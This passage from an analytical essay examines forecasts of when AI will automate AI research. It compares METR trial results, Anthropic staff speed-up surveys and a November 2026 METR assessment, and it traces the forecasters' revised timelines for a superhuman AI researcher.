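The formula uses U − 1 because a speed-up of one means AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's median estimates were U = 2, d = 5 and A = 20. The gain has to grow 19-fold, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

This calculation uses the results of METR's second trial directly. If a task takes 4% less time with AI, the speed-up is 1.04, and if it takes 18% less, the speed-up is about 1.2. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound because METR thought selection effects had lowered its measured speed-up. The table keeps his other two numbers and changes only the starting speed-up.

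| Speed-up in August 2026 | Source of the figure | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | METR's second trial, new developers | spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | METR's second trial, returning developers | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | autumn 2027 |

Using the lowest trial result would therefore delay the date by nearly two years, and using the estimate from Anthropic's staff would bring it forward by about eight months. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 lies between them and is a judgment rather than a measurement. The first trial's result can't be used because a 19% slowdown is a speed-up factor of 0.84, which makes U − 1 negative, and repeatedly doubling a negative number never reaches 20.

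The doubling time is even less certain. Staff in Anthropic's surveys reported a speed-up of 1.25x at first and 4x seven months later, so the reported gain grew 12-fold. Lifland and colleagues accept that staff probably overstate the gain, but argue that this matters little for the trend unless the overstatement has grown. That is true if staff inflate the gain itself by a constant factor, but not if they inflate their overall speed by one. If they overstated their speed by 20% both times, the true speed-ups would be about 1.04x and 3.3x, and the gain would have grown 56-fold. If they overstated it by 50%, as in METR's first trial, the first figure would be a slowdown. The trend depends mostly on the small early gain, which is the hardest to estimate. Kokotajlo chose a slower doubling time than the surveys imply, partly out of deference to other researchers.

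Kwa tried to avoid relying on self-reports by inferring researchers' speed-up from the growth in Anthropic's code output. He gives this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. A commenter calculated that if the rest of the work strictly limits output and coding initially took half of the time, faster coding could at most double the amount of code. A larger rise would suggest that other work had sped up too, but only if the extra code was worth writing, which a count of code can't establish.

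In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario, *AI 2027*. Their August estimate was 70% to 90%. Naam puts the task lengths in the original scenario at more than 100 times those inside the companies. They disagree partly because the forecasters grade the speed of progress on many measures, while Naam compares task lengths.

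### The revision of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

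Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They estimated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly 1 plus 80% of a 0.9 increase. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. They all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. At that stage, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030.

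Others had expected less acceleration too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much. Mowshowitz changed his view only slightly. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

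The new evidence still depends on benchmarks. The 1.9 figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. Errors that inflate every score equally would not affect a growth rate, but leaked answers that became more common during 2026 would. Outsiders can't check how much this matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agreed that AI was speeding up research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details could help others go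 faster.

Economists have also questioned the cause. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Noah Smith summarizes an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that progress had accelerated but that each further step cost more. Naam notes that their analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI.

Naam's short task lengths and METR's doubled pace can both be right because Naam's figures cover only tasks that a model finished alone, while METR found that people still directed the research and that most of the acceleration came from using AI as an assistant. By the earlier formula, c/T − p, a model that succeeds on 80% of its tasks cuts the researcher's time by half if instructing and checking it takes 30% of the time a person would need to do the tasks by hand.
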